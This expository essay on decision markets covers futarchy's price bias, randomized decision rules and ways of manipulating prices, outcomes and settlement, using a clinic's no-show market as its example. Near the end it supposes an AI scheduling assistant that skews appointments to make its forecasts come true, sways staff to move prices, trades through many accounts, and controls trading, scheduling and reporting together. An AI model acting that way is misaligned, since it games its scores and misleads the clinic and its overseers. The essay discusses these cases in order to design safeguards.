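Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that both coin markets give biased prices and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. But he pointed out that the bias requires a particular order of events, which an organization can avoid: traders set a price, then new information arrives, then someone decides.

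The clinic's manager could phone the other clinic before trading ends, tell the traders what the other clinic said, and decide as soon as the market closes. If the manager can't share the information, anyone else who has it should be allowed to trade on it.

The clinic's rule from the futarchy example doesn't meet this standard. It averages prices over two weeks, so bad news in the second week can stop the switch. Traders will allow for this in the first week by bidding too little for the text contract. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, recommends measuring prices over a short, publicly known period, and paying more for information just before that period so that less news arrives during it.

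If nobody knows when the information will arrive, Hanson would add waiting as a third option. Suppose the manager can't reach the other clinic for two weeks.

| Option | Average gain over keeping phone calls |
|---|---|
| Switch now | −$1,600 |
| Wait two weeks, then switch only on good news | about $1,860 |

Waiting gives a 50% chance of a $4,400 gain, minus a small amount for the lost time. With a separate contract for each option, nobody would confuse a switch today with a switch after good news. But a small clinic might struggle to find traders for a third market.

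Hanson also considers the bias rare. One of his diagrams shows the possible values of a company's stock if the company keeps its chief executive and if it doesn't. If the company knows those values when it decides and traders don't, the prices can favor the wrong choice. Hanson says he had to look for a worst case to get this result, and that the problem mostly disappears when the two values are related in other ways. His diagrams aren't based on data, so they don't show how often real decision makers learn something important after the prices are set.

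### When only the prices decide

Hanson's simplest remedy is to base the decision only on the prices, so that no outside information can affect it. Dynomight replies that other people's trades are also information. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the organizer will flip it only if the contract closes above 50 cents. If other traders know more than you do, the price is more likely to close above 50 cents when the chance of heads is higher than you thought. So it makes sense to pay a bit more than 40 cents, and the price will overstate people's estimates of the chance of heads.

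In the comments, So8res objected that this reasoning fails for whoever pushes the price past 50 cents. If you accidentally raise it from 40 to 51 cents yourself, shortly before the market closes, you learn nothing new about the coin, so you should sell. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knows they are trading last has a reason to be honest in this case, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment to trade.

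In the same discussion, Hanson argued that prices move toward whichever forecast wins bets, and that decisions should use that forecast too. That is right if the manager decides at the moment the price is set and knows nothing the traders don't. But it is wrong for the messaging system, where the forecast that wins bets is 30% and a manager who switches today faces a 60% chance.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that the bias would be common even in markets with full control over policy. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Building it would do slight harm, but traders might expect it to be approved only if the economy were strong enough to afford it.

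Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, and the bull lowers welfare by 2. Traders think the proposal has an 80% chance of passing in good times and a 20% chance in bad times.

| | Welfare if the proposal passes | Welfare if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the contracts are worth | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 90 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 |
| What the decision would cause | 78 | 80 |

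The prices favor the bull by 22 points, although it does harm. The same reasoning could defeat a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. The post calls such expectations self-sustaining superstitions. If traders expect approval in good times, anyone with good news about the economy will buy the "approved" contracts, which makes approval in good times more likely.

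The 22-point gap in this example should not last, because traders would soon be almost certain that the bull would be approved. Approval would then give no information about the economy, so the "approved" price should fall to about 78. But the price for rejection might stay at 68. A trader who knows that 80 is the right figure can buy at 68, but gets only a refund if the bull is approved anyway. To profit, the trader needs enough money to push the rejection price above 78 and keep it there until the decision. In a small market, perhaps nobody has that much.

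The post answers three objections. It accepts that futarchy may suit cryptocurrency projects, where a show of confidence can itself raise a token's value. It grants that some philosophers defend choosing actions by what they are evidence of, but argues that public policy should depend on what works. It also says that someone who traded only on the bull's true effect would lose money. This last answer is right as long as approval is correlated with good times, but not once everyone can see that the bull will be approved.

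### Lying about the option you want rejected

Refunds create another problem, because a trader who lies about an option loses no money if the lie gets that option rejected. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance that solar will be profitable and a 40% chance for wind. The last trader agrees with the price for wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third.

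An honest last trader would correct only the solar forecast. The company would then choose wind, cancel the solar market and pay the trader nothing, since the wind forecast was already right. But if the trader also falsely claims that wind can't succeed, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast. So when there is more than one market, the last trader sometimes has a reason to lie.

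The same thing could happen at the clinic. Suppose the text contract correctly trades at 30 cents and the call contract at 22, and the clinic will switch if the gap between them at closing is below 25 cents. A receptionist knows that the call contract should cost only 10 cents. If they push it down to 10, the gap will be 20 cents, so the clinic will switch and their trades will be void.

Under Hanson's market rule with b = 100, the receptionist can also spend $9 to raise the text contract to 36 cents. The gap is then 26 cents, so the clinic keeps its phone calls and refunds the $9. The receptionist has an expected profit of about $5 on the call contract. The clinic misses a switch that would have gained it $2,000 on average.

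A different scoring rule can't prevent this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the MAX rule, under which the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader under the MAX rule. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that a decision market can give traders an incentive to forecast honestly only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

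Their proof starts with prices at which the clinic is sure to keep its phone calls. Two traders agree about phone calls, but one thinks text messages have a 30% chance of passing 12% and the other thinks 90%. The clinic will never test text messages, so any given report earns both traders the same expected payment. The same report is therefore best for both traders, but it can't be honest for both. Dynomight proved a similar result for a single market that cancels all trades below a fixed price.

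Chen and colleagues also show how to restore traders' incentive to be honest. The decision maker picks an action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the payments by the chosen action's probability. If that probability was 10%, the payments are multiplied by ten, so on average each market pays traders as if its action were certain to be chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked.

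The decision maker can choose the preferred action with a probability as close to 100% as they like. This contradicts the claim in *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* that no payment scheme can both reward causal forecasts and let people act on them. But the theorem covers only traders who consider one trade at a time and don't care which action is chosen, so it doesn't rule out someone misleading other traders to profit from a later trade.

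### What a random choice would cost the clinic

The clinic could choose at random, giving the option it prefers a 97.5% chance and the other a 2.5% chance. In the messaging example, a manager who has to decide without phoning the other clinic would prefer phone calls, but the random draw would make the clinic switch one time in 40, at an average cost of 2.5% × $1,600 = $40. If passing 12% did $100,000 of harm, the average cost would be $800. If the switch might seriously endanger patients, the manager shouldn't leave the choice to chance.

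Randomizing the decision does little by itself to reduce the bias. Suppose the manager does phone the other clinic, then switches 97.5% of the time after good news and 2.5% of the time after bad news. With ordinary payments, the text contract is worth 0.975 × 30 + 0.025 × 90 = 31.5 cents, barely above the original 30. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* correctly calls this kind of randomization ineffective.

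Dividing each payment by the chance of a switch corrects the contract's value. That chance is 97.5% after good news and 2.5% after bad news, so the payments are multiplied by about 1.03 and 40 respectively. Good and bad news then count equally, and the contract is worth the average of 30 and 90 cents, which is the correct 60. The manager can therefore still act on late news, as long as they set the chances before the draw and report them truthfully.

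But if payments are 40 times as large, the owner and the traders need much more money available. With b = 100, the owner's maximum loss on one market would rise from $69 to $2,773 in the unlikely case, although the average loss would stay within $69. A trader who moves the price from 50 cents to 80 would need $3,665 instead of $92, which is more than most receptionists could put up. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the owner's risk to someone else, but that doesn't help the traders.

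Dynomight's 2022 post describes a simpler method. The manager rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the manager decides freely, using the prices and anything else they know. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. The clinic again takes the worse option one time in 40. Each contract also counts only one time in 40, so the sponsor has to offer 40 times the usual subsidy to keep traders interested.

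*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes counting the bets only 0.1% of the time and making the subsidy 1,000 times as large. The post argues that this would cost little more on average, because the sponsor could insure against having to pay. Commenters objected that traders would tie up their money in bets that almost never count, and would want extra compensation for such uncertain profits. One suggested running 1,000 markets and counting only one, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

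When bets rarely count, people who want a particular decision can also manipulate prices more easily. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, bets count only when a coin flip decides who gets a government contract, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise, officials usually choose the company with the best market price. A company could profitably risk almost 160 times the contract's value to inflate its price, because it would lose the money only 0.5% of the time. A larger subsidy would attract more people to bet against the company, but they would also need a lot of money.

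Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the prices favor. For the clinic, this would mean keeping the phone calls a little longer, which is safer than imposing text messages at random. But as Hanson acknowledges, random rejection improves only the estimate of what happens without the change. The contract on text messages would still count mostly after good news.

Two other approaches avoid random choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) draws on methods that substitute other people's reports for an outcome nobody can observe. Chen and colleagues consider asking a single expert for a recommendation and paying according to how well it turns out. If the clinic rewarded its assistant with points in proportion to the money gained, and the assistant had no other stake, it would do best to recommend the option it thought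 better. But the manager would learn little about the rejected option. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, the only honest forecast one can obtain is the expected value of the recommended action.

Random choices make more sense for an organization with many decisions. Dynomight suggests that a research funder open markets on 100 possible trials, run a random 5% of them, and use the prices to choose others. A chain of clinics could do the same with 20 ideas for reducing missed appointments. A single clinic would probably do better to phone the other clinic before the market closes.

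## Manipulating the price, the outcome or the ruling

The company that sells the text-messaging system wants the clinic to switch, so it could manipulate the price by trading to push the text contract too low. If it has bet on a low rate of missed appointments, it could also manipulate the outcome by helping to keep the rate low, or the ruling by persuading a receptionist to record missed visits as rescheduled. A defense against one kind of manipulation often does nothing about the others.

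### What a small push costs

Suppose the best available information puts the chance of passing 12% at 50% with text messages and 22% with phone calls. The clinic switches to text messages only if the gap between the two contracts is below 25 cents, so it keeps phone calls if the prices match these chances. The company can win the sale by holding the text contract at 45 cents instead of 50, which narrows the gap to 23 cents. The table shows the cost of moving the price under Hanson's market rule with b = 100, and what someone who knows the right price could expect to earn by moving it back.

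| Price after the push | Money the company puts up | Average profit from reversing the push |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | $10.5 | $0.5 |
| 40 cents | $22.3 | $2.0 |
| 20 cents | $91.6 | $22.3 |

The last column also shows the company's average loss, assuming the contract counts. Pushing the price to 20 cents offers a decent profit to anyone who notices. Pushing it to 45 cents offers a profit of only 50 cents, which is too little for anyone to study a clinic's attendance records.

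### Why manipulators might improve a price

Hanson has long argued that manipulators make prices more accurate on average. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he responds to the journalist Matt Yglesias, who worried that oil and coal companies would gladly lose money in a climate market if the false price weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson argues that a manipulator's trades are unrelated to what a contract is worth, so informed traders can expect to profit from them. When people expect manipulators, a larger number of informed traders take part, and they do more research.

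Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put this argument into a model based on Albert Kyle's work. In Kyle's basic model, an informed trader hides among people who trade for unrelated reasons. If the trading by those people varies twice as much, the informed trader's expected profit doubles. If the informed trader knows no more than before, the price is no more accurate, because that trader also trades twice as heavily. Accuracy improves only if the larger profit leads someone to learn more.

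In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price that the other traders don't know exactly. If they expect a push of about five cents, they allow for it, so the expected part of the push has no effect. The unpredictable part acts like the unrelated trading in Kyle's model and can increase average accuracy. In the clinic's case, everyone should therefore know that the company is trading and which way it wants the price to go.

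Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. An asset could pay one of three amounts, and each trader knew one amount that it would not pay. In some sessions, the experimenters also paid certain traders according to the median price, which gave them a reason to distort it. The other traders anticipated the biased offers and discounted them, and prices were no less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who forecast an asset's value using only market prices. Some traders tried to mislead the observers, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

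Other experiments were less reassuring. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that markets like the one in the 2006 study did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, so manipulators had less accuracy to reduce. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter in which manipulators made prices useless, and inexperienced forecasters tended to guess in the wrong direction.

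### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on Manifold, where the traders didn't know they were in an experiment. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. The raised and lowered groups started 10 points apart, and this gap would have disappeared if other traders had fully corrected the changes.

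The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The table shows how much of it closed in the first week in different kinds of market.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the push | 51% | 19% |

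Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But all three differences fit Rasooly and Rozzi's model, in which traders partly learn from the price. A trader with no other source may take an unexplained rise as a sign that someone else has new information, but has less reason to do so when Metaculus has an independent forecast.

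In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of $15.72 on each. Traders again reversed only part of the push over the following six days.

Random bets had a much shorter effect in Colin Camerer's 1998 horse racing study. He placed bets at a racetrack and cancelled them before the race, and the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors may already agree on roughly what the odds should be, since races happen so often. People betting on a new question don't start with that agreement.

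### How both results can be right

Hanson's claim is about averages, and he accepts that a particular trade can move a price when others think the trader may have information and don't know how eager the trader is to manipulate it. Manifold's traders had no reason to expect two economists to place random bets. If such bets were common, traders might watch for them and correct them faster.

The size of the push also matters. The laboratory manipulators had strong incentives that others could anticipate, while Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by five points, to levels that still looked plausible. They think a much larger push might have failed because nobody would have believed the new price. Their markets were also small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the push, although that is more than the clinic can expect.

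After 60 days, each price was still off by about 2.8 points. If the original price was exactly right, an error of that size adds 0.028², or about 0.0008, to the expected Brier score, which is too little to notice in a market's record. But an error of three points can still change a decision when the price is close to the clinic's 25-cent limit, so a market that is accurate on average can still be easy to manipulate in such cases.

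To make small manipulations less useful, the clinic's manager could treat the market as undecided when the prices are within, say, five cents of the limit, and ask the traders for their reasons. A manipulator would then have to move the prices further, which would give other traders a better reason to correct them.

### Ignoring a good price

People can also lose the benefit of a market by suspecting manipulation that isn't happening. Choo and colleagues ran 14 sessions with students at the University of Exeter. In each round, one of three policies was right. Eight traders, who each knew that one particular policy was wrong, traded contracts on the three policies for two minutes. Four managers then saw all the trade prices and voted. Each manager gained 400 points from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one, and gained 100 from keeping the status quo.

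In some rounds, two of the traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew when traders had this incentive. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of it.

| | Right policy had the highest price | Votes for the policy with the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
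| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, and people suspected them | 68% | 58% |

In the second row, the prices were as good as in the first, but managers followed them less often. If each vote had decided the policy on its own, the managers would have earned only 63% of what they could have earned by always following the highest price.

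With manipulators present, following the highest price still beat the status quo on average. The managers did worse than the status quo because they often voted for a policy that the prices did not favor. They had reason to be cautious, since in five of the 14 sessions, following the prices in the rounds with manipulators would have earned less than the status quo. But they would have done better to consider how far apart the prices were. When the highest price was at least four times the next one, it was on the right policy in 25 of 28 rounds, even with manipulators.

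A manager who already disagrees with the assistant has an extra reason to suspect manipulation, since it is a convenient explanation for an unwelcome price. The clinic therefore needs safeguards that the manager can see and check, because even a market free of manipulation won't settle much if the manager can't verify that.

### Proposals that discourage correction

Someone can also influence a decision market through the proposal itself. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes proposals that leave out important details. Suppose the messaging company keeps its contract terms confidential until the clinic agrees to switch. A skeptical trader thinks there is a 60% chance that the terms are bad, in which case betting against the proposal would make $26. But there is a 40% chance that the terms are very good, and then the bet would lose $60. The trader's expected result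 is 0.6 × 26 − 0.4 × 60 = −$8.40, so the trader stays out, even though the terms are probably bad. (The post's own example has the same figures in thousands of dollars.)

A company could also threaten to make rejecting its product worse for the clinic. If it already supplied the clinic's scheduling software and said it would end support unless the clinic bought its text messages too, traders would expect more missed appointments with phone calls, and the market would favor giving in. The prices would be accurate for this one decision, but a clinic that always refused such threats might receive fewer of them.

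A commenter on the post thought traders would punish an organization for giving in, because one concession invites more demands. The post's author doubted this, since traders assess each proposal separately and approving one doesn't make the next one easier to approve. Either way, a clinic can refuse to open a market until it has the full terms, and leave out any option that comes with a threat. The manager can be the trusted reviewer the post calls for.

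### Causing the event

A bettor who can affect an event may profit from making it happen. The temptation is greatest for unlikely events, because contracts on them are cheap. If the event happens, $100 of contracts bought at 5 cents each pays $2,000, compared with $200 if they were bought at 50 cents each.

A market on an unlikely event, such as a rare disaster, rewards someone who causes it far more than someone who prevents it. In a market using Hanson's rule with b = 100, someone who can guarantee an event that trades at 5 cents can make up to $300 by buying before causing it, while someone who can guarantee that it doesn't happen can make only $5.

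This objection helped end the Policy Analysis Market, a US Defense Department research project on political events in other countries. According to *What are prediction markets?*, the government cancelled it in 2003 within a day of news reports calling it "terrorism futures". Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when terrorists would attack. Critics had also worried that terrorists would manipulate the price by trading to draw attention away from their real targets.

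A more recent example is Kalshi's contract on the number of US measles cases. *How much danger should we accept from prediction markets?* estimates that an infected person could make about $15,000 by spreading the disease to 200 people. Kalshi appeared to limit each member's position to $25,000. That limit probably makes it unprofitable to bring infected people into the country, but someone who is already sick still has an incentive to spread the disease. The post offers no evidence that anyone acted on this incentive.

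At the clinic, the manager controls the reminders. Suppose the clinic has switched to text messages and the manager has bet that the no-show rate won't pass 12%. With a week left, 118 of 1,000 patients seem likely to miss their appointments. The contract will pay the other side if the number reaches 121, so the manager has a good reason to phone a few unreliable patients. The calls would be good for the patients but would ruin the test, because the clinic would conclude that text messages work when phone calls had kept the rate down.

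An assistant that runs the schedule has similar power. If it has bet that the rate will pass 12%, it could offer more patients the early-morning appointments that people tend to miss. An assistant rewarded for good Brier scores has the same incentive even without betting money, because its score improves when its warning comes true. If a developer trained the assistant on those scores, the training could reinforce scheduling choices that made its forecasts come true, even if the assistant never planned to cheat.

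### Moving the number that settles a bet

The best evidence that bettors change results comes from five-minute contracts on Bitcoin, which Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. Each contract paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of the five minutes than at the start. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin on another exchange just before the end and push the price past its starting level.

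*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even and a small push was most likely to change the result. Part of the price movement disappeared within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a lasting effect.

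Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10% of periods with the most unusual trading at the end, about 1,600 in all. When that trading went against a side whose price had implied at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such sides in normal periods.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. In the suspicious periods, these accounts made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. In the other periods, the suspected accounts broke even. The profits are weaker evidence than the trading pattern, because they selected the accounts by profit, and some accounts would have done well by luck. A large late movement would also overturn many results even if it came from real news. The extra trading after the launch, its concentration in close contests and the partial reversals are harder to explain without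 manipulation.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues found that the suspicious pattern largely disappeared after the change. Polymarket's 15-minute contracts had shown little sign of manipulation even before then, probably because ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from the line.

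The clinic's 90-day rate already averages over many appointments, so nobody can change it much on the last day. But the contract's payment still jumps at 12%, so raising the number of missed appointments from 118 to 121 changes it from $0 to $1. If the contract paid in proportion to the rate, the same three appointments would change the payment from 11.8 cents to 12.1 cents, and there would be little reason to cheat.

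### Pressure on the people who decide

A dishonest bettor may find it easier to change the record of an event than the event itself. Goodell Ugalde argues in *How Markets Price Reality* that markets on disputed events give people a financial reason to put pressure on those who establish the facts. Polymarket's token holders can bet on the contracts they rule on, so they may rule dishonestly even without outside pressure.

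The clinic's records depend on a receptionist, who decides whether to mark a patient as "missed" or "rescheduled". Writing the database query in advance prevents arguments about what the words mean, but the query will still count false entries. The receptionist also works for the manager, who may be one of the bettors. The clinic could ask an outsider to phone 20 randomly chosen patients and compare their answers with the records, so that anyone who altered entries would run some risk of being caught.

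Bettors can also corrupt public sources. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* cites a FiveThirtyEight investigation of PredictIt traders who created fake polls to fool other forecasters and the media. Planted reports could also mislead an AI judge. The parties could name the judge's sources in advance and require two that don't copy from each other.

### Betting on the capture of Maduro

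Insider trading is different from the other cases because it can make a price more accurate. *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (Cohen, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a US Army soldier of using confidential information to bet on the removal of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured in January 2026. Prosecutors say the soldier helped plan the raid and turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 on Polymarket (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. Jury selection began on December 7, 2026.

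Prosecutors say the market odds of the events were low, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. The reported amounts imply an average price of about 8 cents. If the accusation is true, the bets made the price more accurate. But the price was public, so the people the raid was meant to surprise could also see it.

Insiders also drive other traders away. People who suspect that someone already knows the answer have good reason not to bet against that person, as in the no-trade theorem. A market with insiders may therefore be more accurate on one question but lose the traders it needs for the next.

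Traders also have trouble telling an insider from a manipulator. A commenter on *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how someone with secret information could move a price from 65% to 64% if other traders would stop a manipulator from moving it to 66%. The other traders see only an unexplained trade in both cases. If they reverse every such trade, they lose the insider's information, and if they accept every one, manipulation works. This is another reason to let traders explain their bets, although an insider with a real secret can't explain theirs.

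The clinic's market depends on inside information, because the manager wants the receptionists to trade on what patients tell them about text messages. An assistant that can read email and medical records is a harder case, because these may contain things that the other traders have no right to know, such as a patient's diagnosis or an employee's plan to resign. The clinic should decide before trading starts which records traders may use.

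### When the manipulator is an AI system

A capable AI trader can use familiar manipulation methods with less effort than a human trader. It could open many accounts and trade small amounts from each, so that its trades seemed to reflect the opinions of many people. It could also watch the price all day and push it again whenever other traders reversed the change. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and they expect that a manipulator who made repeated bets of different sizes could do better.

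Honest AI traders can watch prices all day too and could correct manipulated prices, but they need an incentive. In the clinic's market, reversing a ten-cent push earns about $2 on average and reversing a 30-cent push about $22, so if a forecast costs $8, investigating is profitable only for large pushes. A bigger subsidy, with b = 1,000, would raise the earnings from reversing the ten-cent push to about $20.

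Persuading traders may affect a price more than spending money on trades. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that someone could move a price by leaving the right comments ("manipulation through buzz"), but they didn't test it. An assistant that talks to the manager and the receptionists every day has a much better opportunity to persuade them. If it tells each of them that patients ignore text messages, they may all buy the contract, and the price will look like independent support for the assistant. The assistant could do this without trading, even if it sincerely believes its forecast.

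An assistant may also be able to influence the price, the outcome and the ruling at once, since the same system might trade in the market, run the appointment schedule and prepare the report that settles the bet. Auditors would worry about a human employee who held all three jobs. The clinic can't rely mainly on the assistant's honesty to prevent manipulation, because that honesty is partly what the market is supposed to test.

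### What safeguards would prevent

US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but it is less clear who will enforce this. An article from Santa Clara University reports that more than a dozen states have sued over prediction markets, mainly arguing that they are gambling, while the federal regulator has sided with Kalshi and Polymarket. Four of the regulator's five seats were vacant. A clinic running a private market would have to provide most of its own safeguards against manipulation anyway.

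| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Large pushes, and large profits from causing an event | Pushes spread over several accounts |
| Identity checks | One trader posing as many | Friends or separate AI systems acting together |
| Disclosure of traders and their interests | Passing off a biased trade as independent | Persuasion outside the market |
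| No betting by people who control the outcome | Direct profit from causing the event | Tips to others, or a wish to see a forecast come true |

Position limits work poorly without identity checks. If each account in the clinic's market could stake at most $5, the messaging company could open three accounts to make its $10.50 push. An honest receptionist with one account could reverse only about half of that, so the limit would protect the manipulator. Identity checks also have to cover who controls an AI trader and which model it uses, because ten accounts with different owners can still run on the same model.

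Hanson and Oprea's model suggests that disclosure should help other traders discount a biased trade. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, prices were somewhat better when the presence of manipulators was announced. The right policy had the highest price 75% of the time, compared with 68% without the announcement. But managers were hardly more willing to follow those prices, so disclosure alone may not restore trust.

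A ban on betting by those who control the outcome is the most direct protection against sabotage, but it also keeps the most information out of the market. The manager, the receptionists and the assistant all have some control over missed appointments, and they know the most about them. If the clinic bars them all, it may have nobody left who can correct a wrong price.

The clinic could instead let receptionists trade for small stakes, since each affects only a few appointments, and have the manager and the assistant publish forecasts without trading. The messaging company could also submit its evidence without trading. The clinic should also score the assistant on appointments at other clinics, whose results it can't influence, and have someone other than the assistant prepare the final report. If the assistant must keep running the schedule during the 90 days, the clinic could fix the scheduling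 rules beforehand and check a sample of the assistant's changes.
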